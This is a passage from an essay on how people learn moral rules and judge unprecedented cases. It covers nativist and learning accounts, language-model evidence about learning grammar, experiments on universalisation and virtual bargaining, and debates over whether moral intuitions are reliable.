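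The calculation depends on where the examples come from. Parents often scold a child for whatever she has just done. If the girl spills things every day and never has the chance to ignore someone else's mess, three scoldings for spilling are equally likely under both rules, so the odds stay even. She would learn more by leaving her brother's crumbs on the floor and finding that nobody minds.

She also needs to have thought of both rules. A nativist could say that the ability to distinguish doing from allowing is inborn, and that she learns from the examples only which rules use it. Nichols and colleagues can reply that people need this distinction to understand all kinds of actions, so it isn't evidence of a moral faculty. Both sides should agree, however, that the calculation can't give her a rule she hasn't considered. If she has only ever thought about rules against mess, she can't learn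 what to do with a secret from examples of spilled drinks, however many she sees.

### Paths nobody has taken

Railton holds that people learn about morality with the same general abilities they use to learn about everything else, and that they build a model of the world rather than a list of rules. Part of the model is causal and represents what leads to what. Another part is evaluative and represents how good or bad the results would be, for other people as well as for oneself. A person can use this model to simulate a situation they have never been in.

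He starts with research on rats in mazes. As a rat explores, cells in its brain come to represent the layout of the maze, and when it rests, they become active again in sequences that correspond to routes. Some of these are routes the rat has run, but others include directions it has never taken or short cuts it has never used. When the rat later reaches an important choice, activity spreads briefly through the cells that represent the alternative paths ahead. A limited number of runs therefore lets the rat prepare for new ones.

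Railton thinks children build a similar map of their social world. It has to represent other people's aims and feelings, because a child can't predict what people will do from her own point of view alone. Such a map already has much of what people expect of a moral outlook. It is fairly impartial, represents similar cases alike, and includes benefits and harms to others. Railton therefore sees no need for a separate moral faculty. He cites children's early grasp of the distinction between moral and conventional rules as a sign of spontaneous learning. Dwyer took the same finding as evidence of an inborn capacity, and it is compatible with both explanations.

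Railton also turns the argument from the poverty of the stimulus against nativism. To use an inborn rule against harm, an infant would have to recognise harm, tell intention from accident, and divide a stream of movement into actions. She would have to learn all this from experience as limited, and with as little instruction, as she has for learning moral rules. Railton suggests that if general learning can do this, it may be able to acquire the rules too. This is plausible but not proven, because learning to recognise harm and learning which harms are permissible could still be quite different tasks.

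Railton's best example of learning that goes beyond what adults teach is a group of children who become vegetarians in families that eat meat, some from about age six. They mention the suffering of animals more often than children from vegetarian families do. Copying their parents can't explain this, because they extended their concern to animals when no one else at home did. They may, however, have picked up the idea from a friend or a book.

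On this account, the girl with her first secret doesn't need a rule about secrets or a comparison with promises. She knows that people repeat what they hear, so when she imagines telling a classmate, she can expect the story to reach her friend. She remembers how her friend looked when someone laughed at her drawing, and can imagine that look again. Her friend's trust therefore matters to her in a way that the colour of her friend's shoelaces doesn't, because only a breach of trust leads to something she already cares about.

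The explanation works less well if the friend will never find out, because the simulation then contains no hurt feelings and the girl has to see something wrong in the betrayal itself. Perhaps her model also represents how trustworthy people are, including herself, but she would then need to have learned that trustworthiness matters even when nobody will find out. Railton also accepts that, more generally, a model is only as good as the experience behind it. Children who grow up in an unequal society learn its prejudices the same way they learn everything else. He thinks wider experience can correct these prejudices, and cites the rapid change in attitudes towards gay people once many more of them lived openly.

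### Grammar from general learning

The poverty argument for morality gets much of its plausibility from the argument about language, which researchers can now test directly with neural networks. A language model is a network trained to predict the next word or a missing word in a text, without being given rules of syntax. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue that such models show that a system can acquire grammar gradually from use, though they don't think the models make linguistic theory unnecessary.

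Large commercial models are trained on trillions of words, so their fluency doesn't show what a child could learn. The BabyLM Challenge, first held in 2023, limits training texts to 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear by early adolescence. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organised it, report that the winning models did better on their tests than models trained on trillions of words. Much of English syntax therefore seems to be learnable from a realistic amount of language without a built-in grammar.

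Generative linguists dispute how much of grammar is learned. One can say "Which letter did you burn without opening?", but "You burned the letter without opening" needs an "it" at the end. English speakers know this even though sentences like the first are rare. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024), Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir found that networks trained on about as much language as a child hears did not master such constructions. One network improved considerably when they added more examples to its training. They tentatively conclude that ordinary speech contains too few examples for learning such constructions, which is a premise of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

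The same three linguists and Imry Ziv raised another objection in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025). They trained a small model, GPT-2, on various languages and on altered versions that no human community could speak. In most cases it learned both equally easily, contrary to an earlier study by Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024). If children would find the altered languages much harder, they have inborn biases that the model lacks. Those biases would help to explain why human languages resemble one another, though this would not show that children need them to learn English.

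These results weaken the premise that the moral argument borrows from linguistics. People could once reasonably claim that no general learner could acquire a grammar from what children hear, but the dispute is now about particular constructions. A model can be a counterexample to a claim of impossibility even if it doesn't learn as children do. But if grammar turns out to be learnable, that wouldn't weaken the idea that moral competence is generative, since the networks judge sentences that were not in their training texts.

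Nativists about morality could still win the argument in particular cases, as Lan, Chemla and Katzir tried to do for missing objects. They would have to name a moral distinction that children draw, count the examples from which children could have learned it, and show that a general learner fails to learn it from the same examples. Nichols and colleagues made such a count for the distinction between doing and allowing, and the result favoured learning. A similar count for the distinction between means and side effects, which adults find much harder to explain, would be a more demanding test.

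## How do people judge cases that no rule they have learned covers?

A child whose past examples don't supply a rule for a new case might still judge it well if she could work out a rule on the spot. Psychologists have tested several ways people might do this, using cases where neither a familiar rule nor the act's actual consequences would explain the judgment.

### If everyone felt free to do it

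One vote almost never decides a national election, and not voting is usually legal. Many people still think it is wrong, and if asked why, they say something like "What if everybody did that?" In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this way of judging "universalisation".

Levine and colleagues propose that people judge an act by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. The verdict depends on how many people would then do it. Most people don't want to be dentists, so leaving everyone free to become one does no harm. Taken literally, the question "What if everyone did that?" would make becoming a dentist wrong, since a society of only dentists would collapse.

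Suppose fishermen on a lake can buy a powerful new hook. The fish will survive if up to seven people use it, but die out if more do. If only three fishermen want the hook, all three can be free to use it. If ten want it, the same freedom would empty the lake, so it is wrong for any of the ten to use it. This applies even to a man who knows that the other nine won't use it, and whose hook would therefore harm nobody.

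The researchers turn this into a formula. U(n) is everyone's total welfare if n people use the hook, and k is the number who want to. The probability that someone judges it acceptable to use the hook is

1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(k)) + β))

where τ is how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgement, and β is a general leaning towards "unacceptable". With invented values of τ = 1, β = 0, U(0) = 0, U(3) = 1 and U(10) = −1, the probability is 0.73 when three people want the hook and 0.27 when ten do. Someone who considered only what one man's hook would actually do would compare U(0) with U(1), and so would give the same answer in both cases.

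In the main experiment, about 600 people read about John, one of 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. In one version, the others aren't interested in the new hook. In the other, all 19 would like to use it but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook and that no rule forbids it. When the others weren't interested, 76% judged it acceptable for John to use the hook, but only 44% did when the others wanted to use it.

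People might have taken the neighbours' restraint as a sign that using the hook was wrong. A further experiment with 250 people therefore varied only the danger to the fish. The neighbours always refrained out of a commitment to traditional fishing, so their restraint couldn't explain any difference in people's judgments. When there was no danger, 93% found it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 51% when the fish would die out if more than five people used it.

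But most people don't seem to universalise, even in cases designed to encourage it. When 350 people judged John's act six times, each time with a different number of interested neighbours, 55% always found it acceptable and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answer, mostly where the number of interested neighbours crossed the danger point.

Kohlberg had thought that people rarely reason this way without training in philosophy. The researchers also tested 191 children aged four to eleven. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a stone for his collection from a path that children use to walk home. In the first story they heard, children were more likely to allow this when only Jimmy wanted a stone than when all the others wanted one too but had decided not to take any. The effect was small. Of the 180 children who judged two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer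 as predicted, and 11 changed it the other way.

Universalisation produces a new rule, such as "Don't use the hook", as well as a verdict. But people must first decide what to universalise. Letting everybody use the hook would empty the lake, while letting everybody named John use it would probably do no harm. Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose the right description. This is Wittgenstein's problem about continuing a series, and people seem to need something like McDowell's shared sense of what is similar to solve it.

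### What the neighbour would agree to

A stranger offers Hank a million dollars to paint his neighbour's house blue. The usual rule is to leave other people's property alone, but the neighbour might gladly accept a blue house for half the money. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, propose that people sometimes judge such cases by virtual bargaining, imagining what the people affected would agree to if they could discuss it. If the neighbour would want $5,000 to put up with a blue house, a million dollars leaves plenty to share. If the stranger offered only $100, it would be too little to reach a deal, so Hank should refuse.

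The researchers showed each of 360 people one of six offers. Five were sums from $100 to $1 million, and the sixth was a threat to kill Hank's son if Hank refused. Each person judged ten kinds of damage, from painting a mailbox to demolishing the house. Another 100 people estimated how much Hank would want for the same damage to his own property. People were more willing to accept the damage when the stranger offered more, and less willing when the estimated compensation was higher. Still, 59.7% judged every request they saw impermissible.

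A larger offer also does more good overall, so its effect on people's judgments doesn't show that they imagined a bargain. The researchers therefore asked 163 people about a version in which Hank picks a stranger, Steve, from the phone book and can't contact him before deciding whether to paint his house. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house someone repainted by mistake. Only 1.8% said that Hank should take the million and give it to charity, which is what people should have said if they wanted him to do the most good. Equal concern for strangers would have meant giving Carol as much as Steve, but 42.3% said that Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and nobody said that he should pay only Carol. Another 41.7% said that he should refuse.

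A familiar rule, "Pay for the damage you cause", could also explain why people favoured Steve. It's less clear how this rule could explain why many people in the first experiment thought Hank owed his neighbour half the money, however slight the damage. In two further experiments with 727 people in total, participants were more likely to favour accepting the offer and sharing the money if the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably agree than if he was unreasonable and would probably refuse even a deal that left him better off.

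Levine and colleagues chose strange stories so that people could not match them to cases they had judged before. Few participants are likely to have considered what to do about a stranger who pays for blue houses, but they already knew about property, damage, compensation and fair shares. Like the trolley cases, the story combines familiar features in a new way.

### Leaving the queue

Everyday rules also have exceptions that nobody has taught. Most people learn as children not to jump a queue. Yet if a woman has already queued for soup and comes back for a spoon, few people would send her to the end of the line.

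In *When it's not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon and colleagues (2023) studied exceptions to the rule against queue-jumping, using a virtual world where simulated people queue for water. Participants judged those who left the line to get water sooner. To measure whether everyone could have the same freedom, the researchers simulated what would happen if everybody headed straight for the water. Suppose six people are queuing at one tap while another stands idle. If all six felt free to leave the line, they would spread out and finish sooner. With only one tap at the end of a narrow path, they would block one another's way. Universalising, or asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, therefore gives people a basis for treating the two cases differently that the rule "no queue-jumping" alone does not provide.

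The spoon case needs a different explanation, because the woman would hold up people who are still waiting. *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles* reports a study in which people read short stories about would-be queue-jumpers. It explains the participants' judgements by universalisation, virtual bargaining and thinking about what a queue is for. The purpose of a queue is to ensure that people who wait get what they waited for. The woman has already waited, so letting her through serves that purpose, although it breaks the simple rule.

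*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) points out that universalising a queue takes a lot of information and mental effort, so it is probably a slow, deliberate kind of thinking. Everyone in the imagined crowd is planning a route while trying to predict what everyone else will do. *How do People Universalize?* compares people's judgements with models that simplify this task in different ways. In some models, the simulated people look only a little way ahead, and in others they search more thoroughly. The models also differ in how deeply the simulated people reason about one another. At the lowest level, a person ignores everyone else's plans. At the next, she assumes that the others are ignoring hers, and so on.

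Two people could therefore use the same procedure and disagree because one of them stopped reasoning before the point where the crowd reaches the tap. They would differ in performance rather than competence, and researchers could predict the difference from how complicated the crowd's movements are, much as they can predict which nested sentences will overload a reader's memory.

### Beckoning and waving

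Railton, who thinks people judge new situations by simulating them, invented some trolley cases. In Beckon, a large man beside the track can't see the trolley coming. If you beckon to him, he will step forward and the trolley will kill him, but his body will stop it before it reaches five workers. In Wave, you can wave the five off the track, but another man will see you, step onto it and die. Of the 38 students Railton asked in his ethics class, 42% thought one should beckon and 87% thought one should wave. Neither act is violent, so an aversion to using force can't explain the difference.

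Railton suggested that people simulate an act and its results, and also the kind of person who would do it. When he asked the students how they would feel about a friend who had beckoned or waved, 79% said they would trust the friend less for beckoning, but only 13% said so for waving. This distrust wasn't simply disapproval of the act. In the footbridge case, 41% thought one should push the man, yet nobody would have trusted a friend more for doing it.

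McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, noticed a simpler explanation. In Beckon, the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas in Wave his death is a side effect. They wrote the two missing versions, one in which waving uses a man as a means and one in which beckoning kills him as a side effect, and gave all four to 305 students. The gesture made almost no difference to the average rating on a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), which was 4.07 for waving and 4.17 for beckoning. The average was 3.22 when the harm was a means and 5.02 when it was a side effect.

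For their second study, a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before they collected the data, an arrangement called a registered report. The 2,213 participants judged cases involving trolleys, cars, buses and escalators. McHugh and colleagues' statistical model implies that roughly these shares of people would choose to sacrifice one person to save five:

| | Harm is a side effect | Harm is a means |
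|---|---|---|
| No direct force | 79% | 55% |
| Direct force | 67% | 47% |

Both distinctions affect people's judgments, and the one between means and side effects matters more. This supports Mikhail's account, because people drew that distinction in cases about gestures and escalators that they are unlikely to have met. But his rules forbid harm as a means, and a small majority accepted such harm when it involved no force. One of Railton's cases is even harder for Mikhail's account to explain. In it, a man is shoved onto a suicide bomber to save the passengers on a bus, and 55.9% approved of the version in which the man's body was the means of saving them.

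The results count against Railton's suggestion that beckoning is a special betrayal of trust, but they don't refute his wider account. McHugh and colleagues note that the wider account would have been compatible with either result in the first study. The result therefore gives it little support. In the second study, people who would trust someone who made the sacrifice were more likely to choose it themselves. The design can't show whether they chose it because they imagined a trustworthy person doing it, as Railton thinks, or trusted the person because they already approved of the act.

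### Learning how much others count

In *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (2017), Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people judge new cases by how much weight they have learned to give other people's welfare compared with their own, and that they infer these weights from what others do.

Suppose a boy sees his mother give up an hour to save a neighbour two hours' work. If she counts each of the neighbour's minutes as w of her own, then w must be at least 60/120 = 0.5. Another day, she refuses to give up an hour to save him 75 minutes, so w must be less than 60/75 = 0.8. The boy can now predict what she will do in cases he hasn't seen. She will spend ten minutes to save the neighbour an hour, because his hour is worth at least 30 of her minutes, but she won't spend ten minutes to save him 12, because his 12 minutes are worth less than 9.6 of hers.

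The full model infers separate weights for groups such as relatives, friends and strangers, and allows for people who don't always act on their values. Learners then adjust their own weights towards those of the people they care about. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed in computer simulations that such learning could work, but they didn't test whether children learn this way.

Weights would help explain the case of the lock-keeper whose brother is fishing in the side channel, since she could count his life more heavily than a stranger's. They don't explain the judgements about John's hook. His hook benefits him and harms nobody, so anyone who gives other people's welfare a positive weight should permit it in both versions. They also don't explain why Hank should pay Steve but not Carol, since both are strangers and should have the same weight.

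The two approaches could still work together. To universalise or bargain, people need to know what matters to others, which they could learn by watching them. Levine and colleagues also suggest that people might bargain over how much weight to give each other's welfare. Two neighbours who had agreed on this would not have to negotiate every new problem from the beginning.

### Choosing a procedure

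In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) try to unite these procedures. Contractualism is the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people would agree to. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time, information and mental effort. On this theory, the best way to make a decision that affects others would be for everyone affected to negotiate under ideal conditions. That is almost never possible, so people use approximations that take less time and effort. In common cases, they follow an existing rule. In unusual ones, they may imagine a bargain if only a few people are involved, or universalise if there are many. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research, similarly treats universalisation as a way to work out what everyone could agree to.

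If the theory is right, moral competence is generative because people can work out new agreements when no rule they have learned covers a case. But they also need to know when to stop relying on a rule. A rule would save no effort if they had to imagine the bargain every time to check the rule's answer. They might instead look for signs that a case is unusual or that a lot is at stake.

Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, tested the second possibility with a case that people could judge either by a simple rule or by virtual bargaining. About a third of the participants seemed always to follow the rule, and another third always to bargain. Only the remaining third switched from the rule to bargaining when the stakes were high, as the theory predicts. This is some evidence that people choose procedures by weighing effort against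 accuracy, but most participants seem to have kept to one procedure.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory in 2026. Peter Kardos argues in one of them, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, that the procedures may be less hierarchical than Levine and colleagues propose, and that mental capacity alone doesn't determine which procedure people use. The results of Trujillo and colleagues fit this criticism, unless two thirds of the participants happened to find the same procedure worthwhile at every level of stakes. Levine, Chater and colleagues revised the theory and clarified its limits in their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*.

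Defenders of the theory can say that people who always follow the rule are bargaining too, but expect others to insist on the rule. Levine and colleagues (2024) proposed testing this by telling people that Hank's neighbour would gladly accept a blue house in return for some of the money, but is out of town and can't give permission. Those who follow the rule for its own sake should still say no, while those who had imagined an angry neighbour should change their minds. Without such tests, defenders can too easily call any judgement an approximation to an agreement.

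The evidence so far favours several procedures over a single generative system, and people differ in which ones they use. Almost all adult English speakers reject "Is the dog that hungry is barking?", but people were almost evenly divided over John's hook when his neighbours wanted it too, and over whether Hank should paint Steve's house. If moral competence is generative in the way these experiments suggest, it doesn't lead everyone to the same answer.

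None of these experiments tested people on a feature that was new to them, but the procedures might help people judge one. Railton's account had trouble explaining why the girl with her first secret should keep it if her friend would never find out. If she imagines asking her friend "May I tell people?", she can expect a no, even if her friend would never learn that she had told. Universalising gives her another reason, because nobody would confide in anyone if everyone felt free to pass secrets on. Levine and colleagues think "What if everybody did that?" is the wrong explanation of why it is bad to betray a friend, and the imagined refusal does seem closer to the right one. Researchers could find out whether children use either procedure by asking them about secrets before they have learned a rule about them, and varying what the friend would agree to.

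## Are moral judgements about unprecedented situations likely to be right?

People disagreed about whether it was acceptable for John to use the new fishing hook if all his neighbours wanted one too. Psychologists can study how each side reached its answer, but they can't learn from this which answer is right. Linguists rarely face that problem, since what counts as English depends on its speakers. But it seems that competent moral judges could all accept an act and still be wrong.

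### The critics of Rawls's comparison

The philosopher Thomas Nagel used this difference to argue against Rawls in 1973. He argued that native speakers can't all be mistaken about what counts as English, but ordinary people may agree that something is wrong when it isn't. R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, was harsher. *In Defense of a Linguistic Model for Reflective Equilibrium in Ethics* (Prevett, 1990) quotes him as accepting that linguists can test a grammar against what careful speakers say, since speakers are the final authority on their own language. But Hare thought a theory that passes the same test against people's moral judgements is only anthropology, a description of what people think they ought to do.

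Peter Singer asked in 1974 why anyone should trust everyday moral judgements enough to test a theory against them. He suspected that they come from religions people no longer believe in, unhealthy attitudes to sex, and customs that once helped a group to survive. If so, there is reason to doubt them even in familiar situations, and more reason in new ones, because the customs suited a way of life that no longer exists.

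In 1973 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two ways of treating moral judgements. On the "natural" model they are like observations. An astronomer who sees something that no theory explains keeps the observation and waits for a better theory. On the "constructive" model they are like the rulings of a judge, who must be able to state principles that cover both the new ruling and the earlier ones. Dworkin thought Rawls's method made sense only on the constructive model. Suppose someone feels strongly that a new medical procedure is wrong but can't connect the feeling to any principle. Her feeling is evidence on the natural model, but on the constructive model it isn't yet a basis for a public decision.

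Mikhail considers this a false choice and thinks neither model describes Rawls accurately. Against Nagel, he points out that linguists don't accept every judgement that speakers agree on. They count the nested sentence about the mayor's clerk as grammatical, although most people reject it. In both fields, researchers need a theory to decide which judgements reflect competence.

Mikhail replies to Hare and Singer that describing moral competence and justifying moral principles are separate tasks. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (Demont, 2013) explains how he connects them. A principle has some support if it matches people's considered judgements, more if it also helps to explain how children acquire a moral sense, and still more if one can prove that adopting it would be a rational choice. According to a review of Mikhail's book *Elements of Moral Cognition*, his replies depend on reading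 Rawls's early work mainly as moral psychology, which is likely to be controversial.

In *Symposium on "Elements of Moral Cognition" in Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies* (2013), Mikhail calls the three commentaries on his book "terrific", but one commentator, David Enoch, thought Mikhail had missed the force of some of the criticisms. The distinction between competence and performance does not answer Nagel's main point. A citizen of ancient Athens who is too poor to own slaves might be calm and well informed, have nothing to gain, and see nothing wrong with slavery. By Rawls's tests, his view is a considered judgement and therefore evidence of his competence. If slavery is wrong, the competence itself is at fault.

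Mikhail in effect concedes this by separating the two tasks. A correct description of the Athenian's moral grammar might predict his verdict on the people of a newly conquered city, but the prediction would give nobody a reason to enslave them. Demont argues that matching principles to judgements doesn't help either, because any "ought" in the result must already have been in the principles or the judgements. He also warns that the psychologists who build the theory decide which judgements to count, so the theory may fit only because they have left out judgements that contradict it.

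A defender could deny that the Athenian's moral grammar was to blame. Matthias Mahlmann, in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, argues that a main issue in past struggles over justice was who counts as an equal, rather than whether equals deserve equal treatment. On this view, the Athenian shared our principle but misapplied it. That may be true, but many new situations, such as the first embryos in laboratories, raise the question of who or what counts, and a principle that slaveholders and abolitionists share can't answer it.

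### Letting principles correct judgements

Prevett replies to Hare differently, arguing that intuitions can be evidence for a theory without being what the theory is about. A doctor relies on a thermometer's readings, but her diagnosis is about the patient. However, we can check a thermometer against other instruments, whereas we seem able to check a moral judgement only against other moral judgements and our other beliefs.

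Rawls turns this into a method, reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts both their principles and their considered judgements until they fit together. Norman Daniels distinguished a narrow version, which involves only those two elements, from a wide one, which adds background theories about matters such as what persons are, how societies work and what morality is for. Any element can be revised, and each gets its support from the others.

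Suppose a woman sits on a committee that must decide where to bury nuclear waste. The waste will stay dangerous for tens of thousands of years, a problem nobody faced before the twentieth century. At first she feels that people so far in the future are no concern of hers. But she is sure that it's wrong to leave broken glass in a wood where a child may step on it. As Derek Parfit observed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), it seems no better if the child comes along a hundred years later. Her view of the glass fits the principle that a harm doesn't matter less merely because it happens later, which counts against her first feeling about the waste. She can give up the feeling, or restrict the principle if it leads to conclusions she finds even harder to accept.

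A linguist whose rule allows "Yes, I have any wool" has no such choice and must change the rule. Daniels therefore thought that the comparison with linguistics put too little pressure on people to revise their moral beliefs. Prevett replies that linguists do discard judgements when a plausible psychological theory explains how something distorted them. She adds that moral judgements are especially prone to distortion because they affect our interests, our self-esteem and our sense of security. This narrows the difference but doesn't remove it, because the woman changes her mind about the waste when her first feeling conflicts with a principle she accepts, even if nothing distorted that feeling.

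Reflective equilibrium thus lets a person's confident judgements support judgements about cases nobody has met, but it also carries over any mistakes in them. A colleague who starts out certain that nobody owes anything to strangers could reach an equally consistent set of beliefs and bury the waste wherever is cheapest.

### Greene's argument from unfamiliarity

Joshua Greene thinks psychology can tell us when to distrust the judgements we start from. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, sets out the argument of Greene's *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), which runs roughly as follows:

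1. Some moral judgements come from automatic emotional responses, and others from conscious reasoning.
2. Automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them. Our ancestors' experience can do this through genes, as with a fear of snakes. Our culture's experience can do it, as with a fear of guns, and so can our own, as when we touch a hot stove.
3. A problem is unfamiliar if we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" with it.
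4. It would therefore be a "cognitive miracle" if our automatic responses to unfamiliar problems were reliably good, so we should rely more on reasoning when we face one.
5. Many important moral problems, such as climate change and global poverty, are probably unfamiliar.
6. Automatic responses tend to produce deontological judgements, which put rights and duties first. Reasoning tends to produce consequentialist ones, which look to the best overall results.
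7. When we face unfamiliar moral problems, we should therefore trust consequentialist judgements more.

Greene compares the mind to a camera. The automatic settings for portraits and landscapes are quick and usually good enough. The manual mode is slow and easy to get wrong, but he told the website Edge that it "allows you to tackle new kinds of problems".

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) uses research on animal learning to explain why automatic responses might fail. A rat with a mental map of a maze can plan a new route if the cheese moves. But a rat can also learn without a map, by attaching a good feeling to an action that has brought a reward before. Researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let them eat until they wanted no more. Under some conditions, the rats still pressed the lever afterwards. Greene imagines a philosophical rat explaining that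 it presses out of duty. He suspects that our horror at pushing a man off a footbridge is a similar habit, which persists even when pushing would save five people.

Suppose that pushing someone off a high place does more harm than good in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. A bad feeling about pushing is then an excellent guide in ordinary life. But the philosopher who devised the footbridge case deliberately chose the one exception, so the feeling's good record is no evidence that it is right in that case.

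Greene says a reliable intuition needs good data, meaning a representative range of cases, and good training, meaning feedback in line with the values we want the intuition to serve. The Athenian had seen slaves every day of his life, so he had plenty of data, but the people around him would have approved of the wrong responses. Greene expects intuitions to work fairly well for cooperation within a group and much worse for disputes between groups, where each side's training has reinforced its own view.

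### Hare's two levels

Hare had reached a similar division of labour by philosophical argument. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished an intuitive level, at which people follow fairly simple principles learned in childhood, from a critical level, at which they work out what would be best for everyone affected. A being with unlimited knowledge and no bias, whom he called the archangel, would need only critical thinking. People who can't think clearly or resist temptation, whom he called proles, would need only intuition. We are all partly like each and have to decide which to imitate on a given occasion.

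We need critical thinking to choose which principles to teach, to settle conflicts between them, and to deal with unusual cases. Hare therefore gave no weight to his opponents' intuitions about fantastic examples, since people acquired those intuitions for use in the ordinary world. But he also warned that someone under pressure can easily persuade himself that his case is an exception, and will often do better to stick to his principles.

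A consequentialist can therefore have good reasons to rely on intuition most of the time. Freiman argues in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* that recent psychology supports this policy for personal conduct, even if utilitarian reasoning is the way to find the correct moral standard. Greene gives much the same advice, and reserves critical reasoning for unfamiliar or controversial cases, particularly those that concern large institutions.

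### What counts as unfamiliar?

To follow that advice, a person has to know which cases are unfamiliar, and Dale argues that Greene gives no usable test. Greene's example is driving a car for the first time, yet a learner can already judge distances and read signs, and has watched other people drive since childhood. If our culture can teach us to fear guns, it can teach us something about cars too. But if any new detail makes a problem unfamiliar, nearly every decision is unfamiliar, because no two occasions are exactly alike. Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the concept.

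That seems too strong, since many useful concepts have blurred edges. Greene's later paper also suggests a better test, which is whether actions still have the consequences they had when people acquired the intuition. Replacing a runaway train with a flood changes little besides the setting. But driving to work feels harmless because, for most of history, travelling to work did hardly any harm to strangers. Once a billion engines alter the climate, that feeling is no longer a good guide, mainly because it doesn't prompt people to ask whether driving is wrong.

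Another problem is that this test works only if we already know what an intuition should respond to. Greene assumes that a feeling against pushing people exists to prevent harm, and so misleads us in the footbridge case. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a man to stop a trolley will say the feeling is working as it should. The psychology of rats can't settle that disagreement, and brain scans don't help much either. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, argue that evidence about psychological processes matters more to the reliability of moral judgements than evidence about the brain regions involved.

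### The same case in different words

We can sometimes tell that moral judgements are unreliable without knowing the right answer. If a case has a single right answer, a person who reaches different verdicts on two equivalent descriptions of it must be wrong about at least one. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One was certain to save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Others read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and only 22% chose it.

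At least half the people would therefore have changed their answer with the wording. Suppose there is a right answer and equal numbers read each version. If the certain programme is right, (72 + 22)/2 = 47% of the answers were correct, and if the gamble is right, 53% were. Either way, people did about as well as if they had tossed a coin.

Wording can have a smaller effect on trolley judgements. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz (2008) found that 90% of people thought it permissible for a man called John to turn a trolley towards one person, but only 65% thought so when the story put the reader at the switch. If the two groups were alike, between 25% and 45% of people would change their answer with the wording, so most would not. Results like these give less reason to distrust moral judgement in general than the disease problem does.

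Philosophical training doesn't seem to make moral judgements less sensitive to how cases are presented. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) compared 324 professional philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities, and found that the order of the cases affected all three groups about equally. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse, so testing principles against cases can pass the effect on to the principles. Their 2015 study, which *A Linguistic Analogy* cites against Mikhail, found that order and wording affected even philosophers who reported expertise on the issues in question. Making people wait and think about other ways to describe the case didn't reduce the effects.

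These results only partly fit Greene's argument. If unfamiliarity were the main source of unreliable judgement, specialists who had thought about trolleys for years should have done better. The results also cast doubt on his remedy, because these philosophers had the time and skill to reason.

### Does reasoning do better?

Conscious reasoning needs premises, and premises such as "It is better to save five people than one" and "A stranger's life counts as much as a neighbour's" are themselves intuitions. No generation learned by trial and error to care equally about people on other continents. If only trial and error can make an intuition reliable, it would take as much of a miracle for the premises of consequentialism to be reliable as for our horror at pushing someone to their death. Hare tried to avoid this problem by deriving his critical thinking from the logic of moral words and the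 facts alone, but few philosophers think the derivation works.

Greene accepts that moral theory can't do without intuitions. He proposes "double-wide" reflective equilibrium, in which people also consider what science has found about the processes behind their principles and judgements. A woman who learns that her answers depend on how a question is worded can look for the ones that stay the same when it is reworded. This is sensible advice, but it favours consequentialism only if consequentialist intuitions hold up better than rival ones under this scrutiny.

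People also make mistakes when they reason, and Greene notes that each extra step is another chance to go wrong. If an argument about nuclear waste has ten independent steps and a person gets each right 95% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An intuition that is right only 70% of the time would then be the better guide. Showing that intuition is weak in new cases is therefore not enough to show that reasoning should lead, because we also need to know how reliable reasoning is in those cases.

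Conscious reasoning doesn't always favour consequentialism either. Someone who universalises about John's hook is reasoning explicitly about a new problem, yet she will conclude that he shouldn't use it, even though doing so would be harmless.

Some automatic responses extend to new cases. In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson reported attaching lights to people's joints and filming them in the dark. Viewers who had never seen such a film recognised a walking person almost at once. Their visual systems had learned something general about how bodies move, which still applied when only a few dots were visible. People understand new sentences just as quickly. If Railton is right that people learn models of their social world, moral intuitions could extend beyond past cases in the same way.

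Greene concedes that some moral intuitions may rest on unconscious models, but replies that such models are still hard to change. If English suddenly needed a different word order, the new sentences would still sound wrong long after we had learned the reason for them. The comparison with language supports both sides, because linguistic intuition is very good at judging new sentences in a language we know but nearly useless for a new language. By analogy, we could expect moral intuition to do well with new combinations of familiar features if those features matter in the way they always have, and to do badly when the situation changes which features matter.

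### What makes an answer right?

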